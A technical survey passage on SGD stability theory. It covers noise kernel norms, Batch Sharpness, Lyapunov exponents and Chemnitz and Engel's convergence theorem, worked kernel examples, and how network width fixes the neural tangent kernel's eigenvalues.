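| Frobenius norm with alignment | 0.632 | 2.64 | 31.6 |
| Coherence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.6 |
| Trace | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Noise kernel norm | 0.5 | 0.575 | 2 |
| Exact limit | 0.5 | 0.560 | 2 |

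The Frobenius test does badly on the second kernel because the second example's short gradient limits the guaranteed alignment to 0.32. The noise kernel norm K is the most accurate test on these kernels but can fail on others. Agarwala and Pennington simulated linear regression with 100 examples, 120 parameters and batches of 5. K predicted the onset of divergence when the eigenvectors were spread out, even with a wide range of eigenvalues. When they added a random diagonal matrix to the kernel, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few examples each, and SGD became unstable at values of K well below 1.

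### The noise kernel norm during training

These tests describe a fixed minimum, but the kernel changes during training, so one can also ask whether SGD moves towards its stability limit, as GD does. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that under full-batch GD the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. Its results did not extend to SGD, and it left open how to model SGD's stability.

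Agarwala and Pennington trained a fully connected network on 2,500 MNIST images with the squared loss and computed K exactly. With B = 1 and small steps, K stayed well below 1 and the loss fell slowly. At intermediate step sizes, K rose above 1 and then settled below it, while the loss fell quickly. At larger step sizes, K stayed above 1 for a long time and progress was slow. After 480 epochs, K was between 0.7 and 0.9 over a wide range of step sizes. The lowest losses came from runs that ended with K between 0.6 and 0.8. The largest eigenvalue predicted the final loss poorly.

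They used the trace approximation, with a correction for momentum, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum, weight regularisation and a decaying step size. At batch size 128, the estimate rose early, stayed level for much of training and fell as the step size decayed. It stayed of order 1 across initial step sizes that varied by a factor of 100. Test error was lowest when the estimate's median over training was between 0.4 and 0.8.

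The paper summarises these results by saying that K stabilises near 1, but the final values in the MNIST runs were clearly below 1. This makes sense in practice because noise slows every mode when K is close to 1, while GD at its edge of stability is slow in only one. SGD therefore seems to train well when K is some way below 1.

### Batch Sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, track a different quantity. Let L_B be the loss on a random batch and H_B its Hessian. Batch Sharpness is

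E[∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B]/E‖∇L_B‖²,

the average curvature of the batch loss along the batch's own gradient. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖∇L_B‖² + (η²/2)∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B. On average this is negative exactly when Batch Sharpness is below 2/η.

The experiments used a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss. Batch Sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size. The full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and this level was lower for smaller batches.

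A quantity can sit at 2/η even if curvature has not adapted to the step size. If the loss neither rises nor falls on average, the ratio of E[∇L_Bᵀ H ∇L_B] to ‖∇L‖² must be close to 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano point out that this happens even on a flat quadratic, where noisy gradients make SGD jitter around the minimum. They therefore raised the step size or reduced the batch size during training, after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. The loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness then settled near the new threshold. The full-batch sharpness had been below both the old and the new 2/η, so it could not have caused the spike. This is the strongest evidence that Batch Sharpness marks the edge for SGD. All the experiments used image classification without momentum. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that SGD with heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum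 also trains at such an edge, which depends on the batch size.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer an explanation for the lower full-batch sharpness. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector of the Hessian and y the excess of the sharpness over 2/η. One step turns x into −(1 + ηy)x plus noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along that eigenvector. Training pushes the sharpness up at a rate α, and the third derivative of the loss pushes it down at a rate βx²/2, so the two balance when the mean of x² is 2α/β. With noise, the mean of x² can stay constant only if y is negative:

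y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α).

With η = 0.01 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tanh network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 under GD, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the sharpness was about 202 under GD and 131 with batches of 50. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, the formula predicts that the gap is too, and the measured exponent for the tanh network was −1.27. The size of the gap is less well tested, because the prediction depends heavily on how α is measured. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law, but they measured the gap from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the GD plateau. The baseline can change the sign of the gap, since the tanh network with batches of 1,000 ended above 2/η but slightly below the GD plateau.

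### Do the two findings agree?

At an interpolating minimum with B = 1, one can write both quantities in terms of the kernel. The batch gradient is rᵢgᵢ and the batch Hessian is gᵢgᵢᵀ, so

Batch Sharpness = Σᵢ rᵢ²κᵢ² / Σᵢ rᵢ²κᵢ.

Batch Sharpness is an average of the diagonal entries κᵢ of G, weighted toward examples with large residuals and gradients. If all the κᵢ equal κ, Batch Sharpness is κ and K is ηκ/2, so Batch Sharpness reaches 2/η exactly when K reaches 1.

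If the κᵢ differ, K and Batch Sharpness can give different results, because K depends only on the kernel and Batch Sharpness also depends on the residuals. In the first case, where the residuals are unrelated to the gradient norms, Batch Sharpness is Σκᵢ²/Σκᵢ, and K is at least η/2 times this. A run with Batch Sharpness at 2/η should therefore have K of at least 1, but Agarwala and Pennington measured values of K from 0.7 to 0.9.

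The numbers are easier to reconcile if the large residuals are on examples with large gradient norms, which raises Batch Sharpness and leaves K unchanged. Linearised SGD produces this pattern. For the kernel [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]] at its exact stability limit, the mean squared residual on the first example is about six times that on the second. Batch Sharpness is then 8.6% above 2/η, while K is 0.97. A Batch Sharpness slightly above 2/η is therefore compatible with mean-square stability, but the effect in this example is too small to account for K = 0.7.

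The two papers also describe different dynamics. Agarwala and Pennington saw K rise above 1 once and return slowly, while Andreyev and Beneventano saw Batch Sharpness spike and recover repeatedly. The networks, data and batch sizes differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Measuring both quantities in the same runs at B = 1, and recording each example's residual, would show whether the uneven residuals explain the difference.

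## Almost-sure stability of SGD and the Lyapunov exponent

Mean-square stability concerns an average over all runs, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Chemnitz and Engel's theorem for SGD instead uses almost-sure stability, which describes the behavior of almost every run. A product of random numbers shows that a process can meet one criterion and not the other.

### A random product in one dimension

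Start at x₀ = 1 and multiply at each step by 1/3 or by 2, with equal probability. The logarithm of xₜ is a sum of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers its average per step tends to

½(log 2 − log 3) ≈ −0.203

for almost every sequence of factors. A typical path shrinks by a factor of about 0.82 per step and is near 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ after 100 steps. Each step also multiplies the mean square by

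½(1/9 + 4) = 37/18 ≈ 2.06,

so after 100 steps the mean square is about 2 × 10³¹. (The paper prints 19/9 instead of 37/18, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

After 100 steps, only about 1% of the paths are above their starting value, and most of these are still too small to matter for the mean square. Nearly all of the mean square comes from paths that doubled in about 97 of the 100 steps. Only one path in roughly 8 × 10²⁴ doubles that often, so in practice a simulation would never contain one.

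Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, give a version in which the large factor is rare. The factor is 1/2 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.01. The average logarithm is −0.66, so almost every path shrinks quickly, while the mean square grows by about 25% per step.

### The exponent of a matrix product

For a network, the factors are matrices. Write the normal part of the displacement as w₁g₁ + … + w_N g_N. A single-example SGD step on example i subtracts a multiple of gᵢ, so it changes only the coefficient wᵢ, which becomes

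wᵢ − η Σⱼ Gᵢⱼwⱼ.

In matrix form, w becomes (I − ηG[i])w, where G[i] is the kernel matrix with every row except row i set to zero. After t steps on the examples i₁, …, iₜ, the matrix that has acted on w is

Pₜ = (I − ηG[iₜ]) ⋯ (I − ηG[i₁]).

The Lyapunov exponent of the minimum is the long-run growth rate

χ = lim (1/t) log‖Pₜ‖ as t → ∞.

Chemnitz and Engel, who write λ for χ, call a minimum linearly stable under SGD if χ < 0 and linearly unstable if χ > 0.

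It is not obvious that the limit exists or that it is the same for different runs. The step matrices do not commute, so log‖Pₜ‖ is not a sum of independent terms and the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply. But the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The logarithm for s + t steps is therefore at most the logarithm for the first s steps plus the logarithm for the next t. The two blocks are independent, so aₜ = E log‖Pₜ‖ satisfies

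aₛ₊ₜ ≤ aₛ + aₜ.

For any such sequence, aₜ/t converges to its greatest lower bound. Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem (1968) gives more: for almost every sequence of examples, (1/t) log‖Pₜ‖ converges to the same number. So χ is not random, and

χ = inf over t of (1/t) E log‖Pₜ‖.

It can be −∞, for instance if some product of step matrices is zero. Every average on the right is an upper bound on χ, so a single negative average, at any t, proves that the minimum is linearly stable. (Chemnitz and Engel also state that the averages decrease with t. This is not true for matrix products in general, although doubling t never raises them.)

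The exponent χ depends on the network only through G. Let S be the matrix with columns g₁, …, g_N. In parameter space, the product of the t step matrices, restricted to the normal directions, is SPₜS⁻¹. Its norm and the norm of Pₜ differ by a factor of at most ‖S‖‖S⁻¹‖, which does not depend on t. The logarithm of that factor divided by t tends to zero, so both products have the same exponent. The formula in terms of G also makes sense at parameters that do not fit the data, so one can follow χ during training.

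If all N gradients have the same squared norm κ, no single-example step lengthens the normal displacement when η < 2/κ, and none shortens it when η > 2/κ. Since the gradients span the normal space, χ is negative when η < 2/κ and positive when η > 2/κ. The exact mean-square stability limit is also 2/κ, so almost-sure and mean-square stability can disagree for single-example SGD only if the gradients have different lengths.

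### Comparing the notions of stability

Mean-square stability implies χ ≤ 0. Suppose that E‖Pₜw‖² ≤ K‖w‖² for every w and t. The squared norm of a matrix is at most the sum of the squared lengths of its columns, so E‖Pₜ‖² ≤ NK. The logarithm is concave, and Jensen's inequality gives

E log‖Pₜ‖ = ½E log‖Pₜ‖² ≤ ½ log E‖Pₜ‖² ≤ ½ log(NK).

Dividing by t and letting t grow gives χ ≤ 0. If the step size is strictly below the mean-square limit, the second moments shrink exponentially and the same argument gives χ < 0.

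*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a third notion, convergence in probability, which requires the probability of ‖δₜ‖ > ε to tend to zero for every ε > 0. This is weaker than almost-sure convergence in general, because a process can keep making excursions that become rarer with time. For linearised SGD, the two notions can differ only when χ = 0. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the displacement converges in probability from every start exactly when χ < 0.

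*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) uses the name Lyapunov in a different sense. Stability there means that some function of the parameters decreases on average at each step, and the definition does not involve the Lyapunov exponent.

The random product above shows that almost-sure stability does not imply mean-square stability, but it does not come from a kernel matrix. The linear model f = θ · x with three parameters and inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) gives an example that does. Its kernel is G = [[2, 3], [3, 5]] and its gradients are linearly independent. The GD limit is 0.584.

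Set η = 1/2. A step on the first example then removes the component along g₁ completely, and only the component orthogonal to g₁ remains. A step on the second example multiplies the component along g₂ by −1.5. If k steps on the second example come between two steps on the first, the remaining displacement changes by a factor of

0.9 + 0.1 × (−1.5)ᵏ.

A given k has probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and the average cycle length is two steps. Summing the logarithms over k gives χ ≈ −0.051, so almost every run converges. But with probability 2⁻ᵗ the first t steps all use the second example, and this event alone adds a term to the mean square that grows like (2.25/2)ᵗ = 1.125ᵗ. So at this step size the minimum is stable for GD and almost surely stable for SGD, but SGD is unstable in mean square.

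### Separate intervals of stable step sizes

In the escape example of Wu, Ma and E, the minimum at x = 1 has one parameter and two examples with curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. The exponent has a closed form:

χ = ½ log|(1 − 0.2η)(1 − 3.8η)|.

| η | The two factors | χ | Growth of the mean square per step | GD factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 and −0.9 | −0.105 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.556 | 0.889 and −1.113 | −0.006 | 1.014 | −0.11 |
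| 0.7 | 0.86 and −1.66 | 0.178 | 1.75 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 and −6.6 | 0.688 | 22 | −3 |
| 4.8 | 0.04 and −17.24 | −0.186 | 149 | −8.6 |
| 5.5 | −0.1 and −19.9 | 0.344 | 198 | −10 |

The exponent is negative when the product of the two factors lies between −1 and 1, which holds for η below 0.5595 and for η between 4.70 and 5.26. The first interval ends 1.3% above the mean-square limit of 0.5525, so almost-sure and mean-square stability nearly agree for small steps. The second interval is far above GD's limit of 1, so GD is unstable there. SGD still converges because a step on the flatter example nearly cancels the displacement, which outweighs the 17-fold growth from a step on the sharper one. At η = 5 the first factor is exactly zero, and SGD reaches the minimum as soon as it draws the flatter example.

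This case only illustrates the definitions. The theorem below does not cover it, because two examples with one parameter have linearly dependent gradients, which violates the hypothesis that λmin > 0.

Separate intervals also occur when the gradients are independent. Take the linear model again, now with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0), so that G = [[1, 3], [3, 10]]. For η < 0.2, the sufficient condition of Wu, Ma and E guarantees mean-square stability, so χ ≤ 0. To find unstable step sizes, look at how SGD changes volumes. The determinant of I − ηG[i] is 1 − ηκᵢ, where κᵢ = Gᵢᵢ, so on average each step changes the logarithm of the volume of a small ball in the normal space by

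(1/N) Σᵢ log|1 − ηκᵢ|.

If this is positive, the ball's volume grows exponentially, so at least one direction must grow and χ > 0. Here (1 − η)(1 − 10η) is below −1 for η between 0.230 and 0.870, so SGD is unstable throughout that range.

At η = 1 it is stable again. The step matrices are

I − G[1] = [[0, −3], [0, 1]] and I − G[2] = [[1, 0], [−3, −9]],

and a step on the first example, then one on the second, then one on the first again, multiply to the zero matrix. A random sequence contains this pattern with probability one, after ten steps on average, and SGD is then exactly on a minimum. So χ = −∞ at η = 1, although the GD limit is 0.367. For η close enough to 1, the product of these three matrices is still so small that the average of log‖P₃‖ is negative, and therefore so is χ.

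Ziyin and colleagues found a more intricate version of this pattern for SGD near the origin of a small two-layer model on N random data points. They mapped which step sizes and noise levels make SGD converge to the origin. With N = 100, the boundaries between stable and unstable regions looked fractal. As N grew, the boundaries became smoother and each region became connected.

The logarithm explains both observations, at least in one dimension. With N examples of curvature aᵢ, the exponent is the average of log|1 − ηaᵢ|, which falls to −∞ at each step size η = 1/aᵢ. Each example thus creates a small interval of stable step sizes around 1/aᵢ, but this interval can be extremely narrow because the example's weight in the average is only 1/N. If 99 examples have curvature 3.8 and one has curvature 0.2, the interval around η = 5 has width of order 10⁻¹²³. On large and varied data sets, such intervals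 are probably too narrow to matter.

By contrast, the mean-square stable step sizes form a single interval, and Cai and colleagues prove that this remains true with momentum, weight decay and a fixed rescaling of the parameters.

### The theorem for single-example SGD

Theorem B of Chemnitz and Engel links the sign of χ to the limit of the full nonlinear algorithm, as their Theorem A does with μ for GD. The hypotheses are those of Theorem A, with non-singularity now required of the update map for each single example. In addition, the minimum θ* must be regular, which means that

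- no squared gradient norm κᵢ equals 1/η or 2/η;
- one cannot split the examples into two non-empty groups such that every gradient in one group is orthogonal to every gradient in the other.

Almost every set of N gradients satisfies both conditions. The theorem then has two parts:

- if χ(θ*) < 0, then θ* is in the support of the limit of SGD, so SGD converges with positive probability to a point in any given neighbourhood of θ* in M;
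- if χ(θ*) > 0, then θ* is not in the support, so some neighbourhood of θ* in M contains the limit with probability zero.

The condition κᵢ ≠ 1/η keeps the step matrices invertible. The first part of the theorem needs only this condition. At κᵢ = 2/η, a step on example i is a reflection, which preserves the length of every vector. If the examples split into two mutually orthogonal groups, SGD acts on two separate sets of directions that never mix, and the proof of the second part needs them to mix.

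In the two linear models above, the step sizes 1/2 and 1 are not regular, because one κᵢ equals 1/η. All other nearby step sizes are regular, and χ is still negative there, because the bounds (1/t) E log‖Pₜ‖ change continuously with η. So Theorem B applies to some minima that are mean-square unstable, and even to some that GD cannot reach. The sign of χ therefore determines exactly where SGD can converge. Mean-square stability is a stronger condition, and at regular minima strict mean-square stability suffices for convergence with positive probability.

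### Why SGD can settle where the exponent is negative

The proof for χ < 0 starts like the one for GD. In local coordinates (v, w), M is the set w = 0, and one SGD step differs from its linearisation by at most δ‖w‖ in a small region around θ*. Under GD every step then shrinks w by a fixed factor. Under SGD, a run can grow for a long time before it starts to shrink, and one gets only a bound of the form

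‖wₜ‖ ≤ Cγᵗ‖w₀‖ with γ < 1,

where C depends on the random sequence of examples. C is finite for almost every sequence, but no single constant works for all of them.

To obtain this bound for the nonlinear algorithm, Chemnitz and Engel choose a number of steps t* for which E log‖Pₜ*‖ is already negative. They make the region small enough that the nonlinear error over t* steps is a small fraction of the linear result. This requires the step matrices to be invertible. The growth over successive blocks of t* steps is then a product of independent random numbers with negative average logarithm, as in the one-dimensional example, and the law of large numbers gives the bound.

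With the bound, the total drift along M is at most δC‖w₀‖/(1 − γ), and a run that starts close enough to θ* converges. The required closeness depends on C, which depends on the sequence. Each sequence has a non-empty open set of starting points from which the run converges. The starting point is independent of the sequence, so it lies in this set with positive probability.

This is weaker than the result for GD, where every run that starts within a fixed neighbourhood of a stable minimum converges. Under SGD, an unlucky sequence of minibatches can drive a run away from the minimum, however close it starts.

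### Why SGD leaves where the exponent is positive

The proof of instability for GD uses a surface of zero volume that contains all nearby starting points from which GD converges to M. SGD has a similar surface for each sequence of examples, but existing theory provides it for only one limit point at a time, and the union of these surfaces over all limit points could have positive volume. Chemnitz and Engel knew of no way to construct a single random surface for a whole piece of M.

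They fix the starting point instead and average over sequences. The idea is to find a function F(w) that is infinite on M and decreases on average at each step:

E[F(wₜ₊₁)] ≤ γF(wₜ) with γ < 1, as long as the run stays near θ*.

Such a function is called a Lyapunov function. Within a given small region, F is at least some constant c > 0. The expected value of F after t steps, counting F as zero for runs that have left the region, is at most γᵗF(w₀). So the probability that a run stays in the region for t steps is at most γᵗF(w₀)/c. A run starts on M with probability zero, so F(w₀) is almost surely finite and this bound tends to zero as t grows.

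In the escape example at η = 0.7, F(x) = 1/|x − 1| works. One step multiplies its expected value by

½(1/0.86 + 1/1.66) ≈ 0.883.

The linear description holds up to a distance of 0.42 from the minimum. A run that starts at distance 10⁻⁵ therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of staying within 0.42 for 200 steps.

With several normal directions, a power of the distance alone may not decrease on average from every direction, because the growth in one step depends on where w points. Chemnitz and Engel therefore use

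F(w) = ‖w‖⁻ᵖ f(w/‖w‖),

where p is a small positive number and f is a positive function on the unit sphere that corrects for the direction. The direction w/‖w‖ is itself a random process on the sphere, called the projected process. To find f, one needs this process to forget its starting direction exponentially fast, a property known as a spectral gap.

The gap does not exist in the usual sense. There are only N possible steps, so the process can reach only countably many directions from a given one, and two starting directions may never lead to a common one. A theorem of Le Page (1982) gives a gap in a weaker sense that compares the two distributions only through averages of Hölder-continuous functions, which take similar values at nearby directions.

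Le Page's theorem requires two properties of the step matrices. First, some sequence of their products, after rescaling, must approach a matrix of rank one, which sends almost all directions toward a single one. This holds when χ > 0, because then ηκᵢ > 2 for at least one example, and repeated steps on that example stretch the displacement along gᵢ while leaving the other components bounded. Second, the products must map every nonzero proper subspace to infinitely many subspaces, so that the process cannot become trapped in a finite number of them. The regularity conditions guarantee this.

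Given the gap, standard perturbation theory gives a suitable f for each small p, with γ ≈ 1 − pχ, which is below 1 because χ > 0. F changes little when w changes by a small fraction of its length, so the inequality also holds for the nonlinear steps close to θ*.

### The boundary case

Theorem B does not cover χ = 0. The support is closed, so it contains a minimum with χ = 0 if there are minima with χ < 0 arbitrarily close by. This should hold at most such points, but it is not guaranteed. Even the continuity of χ along M is not obvious, because an infimum of continuous functions can be discontinuous. Chemnitz and Engel cite a 2023 theorem of Avila, Eskin and Viana, which implies that χ is continuous wherever all the step matrices are invertible, including at every regular minimum. To show that χ takes negative values near a given zero, one would still need to know how the kernel varies along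 M for the particular network. If no stable minimum is nearby, the higher derivatives of the loss should determine the outcome, as they do for GD.

### Larger batches, vector outputs and other optimisers

For batches of size B, let G[batch] be the kernel matrix with every row outside the batch set to zero. The exponent is

χ = inf over t of (1/t) E log‖(I − (η/B)G[batch t]) ⋯ (I − (η/B)G[batch 1])‖.

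With B = N every factor is I − (η/N)G, and χ equals the GD exponent μ.

Chemnitz and Engel prove Theorem B only for B = 1. Extending it to larger batches would require a definition of a regular minimum under which products of step matrices still have Le Page's two properties. Chemnitz and Engel expect the rest of the proof to need only minor changes. A network with q outputs has the same problem even at B = 1, because a step on one training example is then a step on a batch of q rows of G.

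A larger batch can make SGD less stable in the almost-sure sense, but never in the mean-square sense. At η = 4.8 in the escape example, SGD converges almost surely with B = 1, but B = 2 is GD, which multiplies the distance to the minimum by 8.6 at every step.

One can linearise SGD with momentum around a minimum at which the momentum is zero and define an exponent for the combined vector of displacement and momentum. Nobody has proved the corresponding version of Theorem B, and the known results concern mean-square stability. For small batches, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* derives a mean-square limit for SGD with momentum that is approximately the limit for plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β), where β is the momentum coefficient.

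Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, is harder to analyse. Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to this divisor. Gradients approach zero near an exact fit, and the linear approximation holds only where they are much smaller than the constant. Chemnitz and Engel doubt that a stability result for such a small neighbourhood would describe how Adam behaves in practice.

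### Which notion predicts training?

The exponent χ is defined in the limit of infinitely many steps, but a finite run can leave the region around the minimum where the linear approximation holds. In one dimension, we can bound the probability of this. Let p be the positive power for which the average of |1 − ηa|ᵖ over the examples equals 1. Then the expected value of |xₜ|ᵖ stays constant, and by Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that the distance from the minimum ever reaches M times its initial value is at most M⁻ᵖ.

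Mean-square stability with a strictly shrinking mean square means p > 2, so fewer than one run in a million ever moves to 1,000 times its initial distance. For the product of factors 1/3 and 2, p is about 0.52, and the bound on the probability of moving that far is 2.7%. In the second stable interval of the escape example, at η = 4.8, p is about 0.04 and the bound is 76%. So a run in this interval may well leave even if it starts at a thousandth of the distance at which the linear approximation fails. Theorem B still holds, but it guarantees only a positive probability of convergence, which can be small.

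Almost-sure stability therefore determines which minima SGD can converge to, while mean-square stability comes closer to guaranteeing that SGD will stay near a minimum once it is close. In the escape example this distinction hardly matters for moderate step sizes, since p falls from 2 to 0 as η increases from 0.5525 to 0.5595. The gap between the two stability thresholds can be wider for kernels with a few very long gradients, such as [[2, 3], [3, 5]].

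Early stopping creates the opposite problem, because a run can approach a minimum with χ > 0 for a while. In the escape example at η = 0.7, about 0.6% of runs are closer to the minimum after 20 steps than at the start. Chemnitz and Engel point out that this probability is positive even for long runs and decreases at a rate computable from the growth rates of the moments E‖wₜ‖ᵖ for different p. If training stops early, the network can therefore end near a minimum where SGD would never have settled.

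Ziyin and colleagues compared the predictions of mean-square stability and the Lyapunov exponent on a network with one hidden neuron and two weights, trained on 100 noisy data points. The loss has a sharp minimum A with curvature 7.7, a flatter minimum B with curvature 3.0, and a saddle point C at the origin. If SGD starts at A and the step size increases, mean-square stability predicts a jump to B and then divergence, while the Lyapunov exponent predicts a jump to C before divergence. The runs jumped to C at about the predicted step size. Runs that started at B also jumped to C before diverging.

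This is clear evidence for the almost-sure notion, but at saddle points mean-square stability has no chance. The average displacement follows GD, which moves away from a saddle, so the mean square always grows for almost every starting point. Individual runs can still converge if the noise is strong enough. When each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh, where the curvature h is random with a negative mean, expanding the logarithm to second order gives convergence for

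η > −2E[h]/E[h²].

At an interpolating minimum no example has negative curvature, and the test does not show which notion works better there.

In 2025 Chemnitz and Engel suggested tracking χ during SGD training, as others had tracked the sharpness under GD, and left this as an open problem. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, but they counted diverging runs instead of computing χ. They trained a 150-million-parameter language model with Adam and approximated its loss by a quadratic at several checkpoints. On each quadratic they ran SGD with Adam's scaling of the parameters frozen. For most checkpoints they used 25 combinations of step size and batch size, with ten random orders of the data for each combination. They counted a run as diverged when its loss reached 100.

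Some combinations (η, B) were stable even though (η/2, B/2) was not. Under the mean-square criterion this cannot happen, because reducing the step size at a fixed ratio η/B never makes SGD less stable. Meterez and colleagues infer that training passes through phases in which SGD is almost surely stable but not mean-square stable. The inference is plausible but indirect. All runs processed the same number of tokens, so a run with half the batch size took twice as many steps, which gave a slow instability more time to appear.

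In the same experiment, nearly every combination at first diverged after a single large spike, typically caused by rare tokens or seldom-active neurons. A pattern appeared only after the 1% of text sequences with the largest curvature were removed. A few such examples can greatly raise the mean square while hardly changing the average logarithm.

Cai and colleagues prefer mean-square stability as a definition because it bounds the expected size of a perturbation and gives a closed recursion for the second moments. But their test on language models follows a single run, and they note that the test's threshold may differ from the mean-square limit.

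For small data sets, estimating χ at a fixed θ takes little computation once G is known. For almost every sequence of examples, all displacements grow at the rate χ except those in a lower-dimensional subspace. One can therefore follow a single random vector w, rescale it when it becomes too large or too small, and average the logarithm of its growth over the steps. Each single-example step uses one row of G and takes about N multiplications, so 100 passes through 5,000 examples take 2.5 billion. Computing G takes far more. With a million parameters, its 12.5 million distinct entries require about 10¹³ multiplications, and one has to repeat this at every checkpoint.

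Interpreting the estimate is harder. For small η, χ is approximately −ηλmin/N, so when λmin is tiny, χ is just below zero even far from the stability limit, as μ is for GD. It then takes on the order of N/(ηλmin) steps for the decay to become visible. A clearly positive χ is much easier to detect because the growing direction soon dominates w.

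## How network width fixes the kernel's eigenvalues

Every step-size limit so far depends on the kernel matrix G at a minimum, and in general one has to train the network to find G there. But in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, G at a random starting point is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the architecture and the inputs, and training with a moderate step size hardly changes it. One can therefore calculate λmax and λmin, and from them the stability limits, before training starts.

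### The kernel at a random starting point

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(θ, x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼ · x),

and draw all the weights vⱼ and all entries of the vectors wⱼ independently from the standard normal distribution. The derivative of the output with respect to vⱼ is σ(wⱼ · x)/√m, and the derivative with respect to wⱼ is vⱼσ′(wⱼ · x)x/√m. The entries of G are therefore

Gᵢₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ · xᵢ)σ(wⱼ · xₖ) + vⱼ²σ′(wⱼ · xᵢ)σ′(wⱼ · xₖ)(xᵢ · xₖ)].

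This is an average of m independent terms with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, it converges to the expected value of one term as m grows, and its random deviation from that value shrinks like 1/√m.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel has a deterministic limit for fully connected networks of any depth with a Lipschitz activation function. The limit follows from a recursion over the layers. For inputs of dimension n, let C₁(x, x′) = x · x′/n + β², where β sets the scale of the biases. Let a and b be normal variables with mean zero whose variances and covariance are the values of Cₗ on x and x′. Then

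Cₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ(a)σ(b)] + β² and Ċₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[σ′(a)σ′(b)],

and the kernel starts from Θ₁ = C₁ and continues with

Θₗ₊₁ = Θₗ · Ċₗ₊₁ + Cₗ₊₁.

The last term comes from the weights of the newest layer. The product comes from the earlier layers, whose effect on the output passes through the derivative of the activation function. The limit depends on the activation function, the depth and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the random draw of those weights.

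### Why training hardly changes the kernel

Each derivative above is of order 1/√m. If all m units move together, each needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount, because m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. Each term in the average for G then changes by about 1/√m, so G changes by at most about 1/√m.

Jacot and colleagues proved this for gradient flow, which is GD with infinitely small steps, over any fixed time interval. Gradient flow never overshoots, so the theorem has no step-size condition.

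Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a version for GD with finite steps. They assume hidden layers of equal width m, distinct inputs, a limiting kernel matrix with λmin > 0, and an activation function whose derivative is bounded and Lipschitz, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU. Their loss is the sum ½Σrᵢ², and the step size s must satisfy

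s < 2/(λmin + λmax),

with the eigenvalues of the limiting matrix. For the averaged loss used here, the condition is η < 2N/(λmin + λmax). That is the best step size for linearised GD, and the proof relies on the fact that below it no mode has a factor larger in size than 1 − ηλmin/N.

The theorem compares the network with its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion of the output around the starting point θ₀. With probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the random start, the following quantities stay of order 1/√m through all of training:

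- the difference between the outputs of the network and of its linearisation, at any input of length at most 1;
- ‖θₜ − θ₀‖/√m, so the total movement of the parameters does not grow with the width;
- the Frobenius norm of Gₜ − G₀.

The proof is by induction over the steps. Suppose that the residual has shrunk by at least a fixed factor at every step so far. Each step's length is proportional to the residual, so the total length is bounded by a geometric series, and θ is still within a bounded distance of θ₀. Within that distance G changes by only about 1/√m, so the next step also shrinks the residual. If G always equalled its limit, the factor would be 1 − ηλmin/N. Lee and colleagues reduce the rate ηλmin/N by a third of its value to allow for the difference between G₀ and the limit, and by another third to allow for the change in G during training, which leaves a factor of 1 − ηλmin/(3N).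 This argument requires a width that grows like λmin⁻⁴.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the kernel moved even less than the theorem allows. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and the change in G shrank roughly like 1/m. The gap between G₀ and the infinite-width limit shrinks only like 1/√m, so at practical widths the random start shifts the eigenvalues more than training does. The measured G₀ also predicted the training curves better than the limiting formula did. A residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with momentum and batches of 8, also stayed close to its linearisation. The agreement worsened with more training examples and improved with more width. The experiments used step sizes small enough for GD to resemble gradient flow, so they do not test the step-size condition.

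### The step size in the standard parametrisation

Most training code has no factor 1/√m in the network's formula. It draws the weights with variance proportional to 1/m instead. The initial function has the same distribution in this standard parametrisation, but its derivatives are larger. With one hidden layer, the network is f = Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼ · x), and the vⱼ have variance 1/m. The output weights then contribute the sum

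Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · xᵢ)σ(wⱼ · xₖ)

to Gᵢₖ, which grows in proportion to m. So λmax is proportional to m, and the GD limit 2N/λmax is proportional to 1/m. If one doubles the width, the largest stable step size halves.

Lee and colleagues prove their theorem in this form, with step size η₀/m, where η₀ satisfies the condition above for the limit of G/m. Jacot and colleagues note that a step size of 1.0 with the factors in the formula behaves like a step size of 0.01 in a standard network of width 100.

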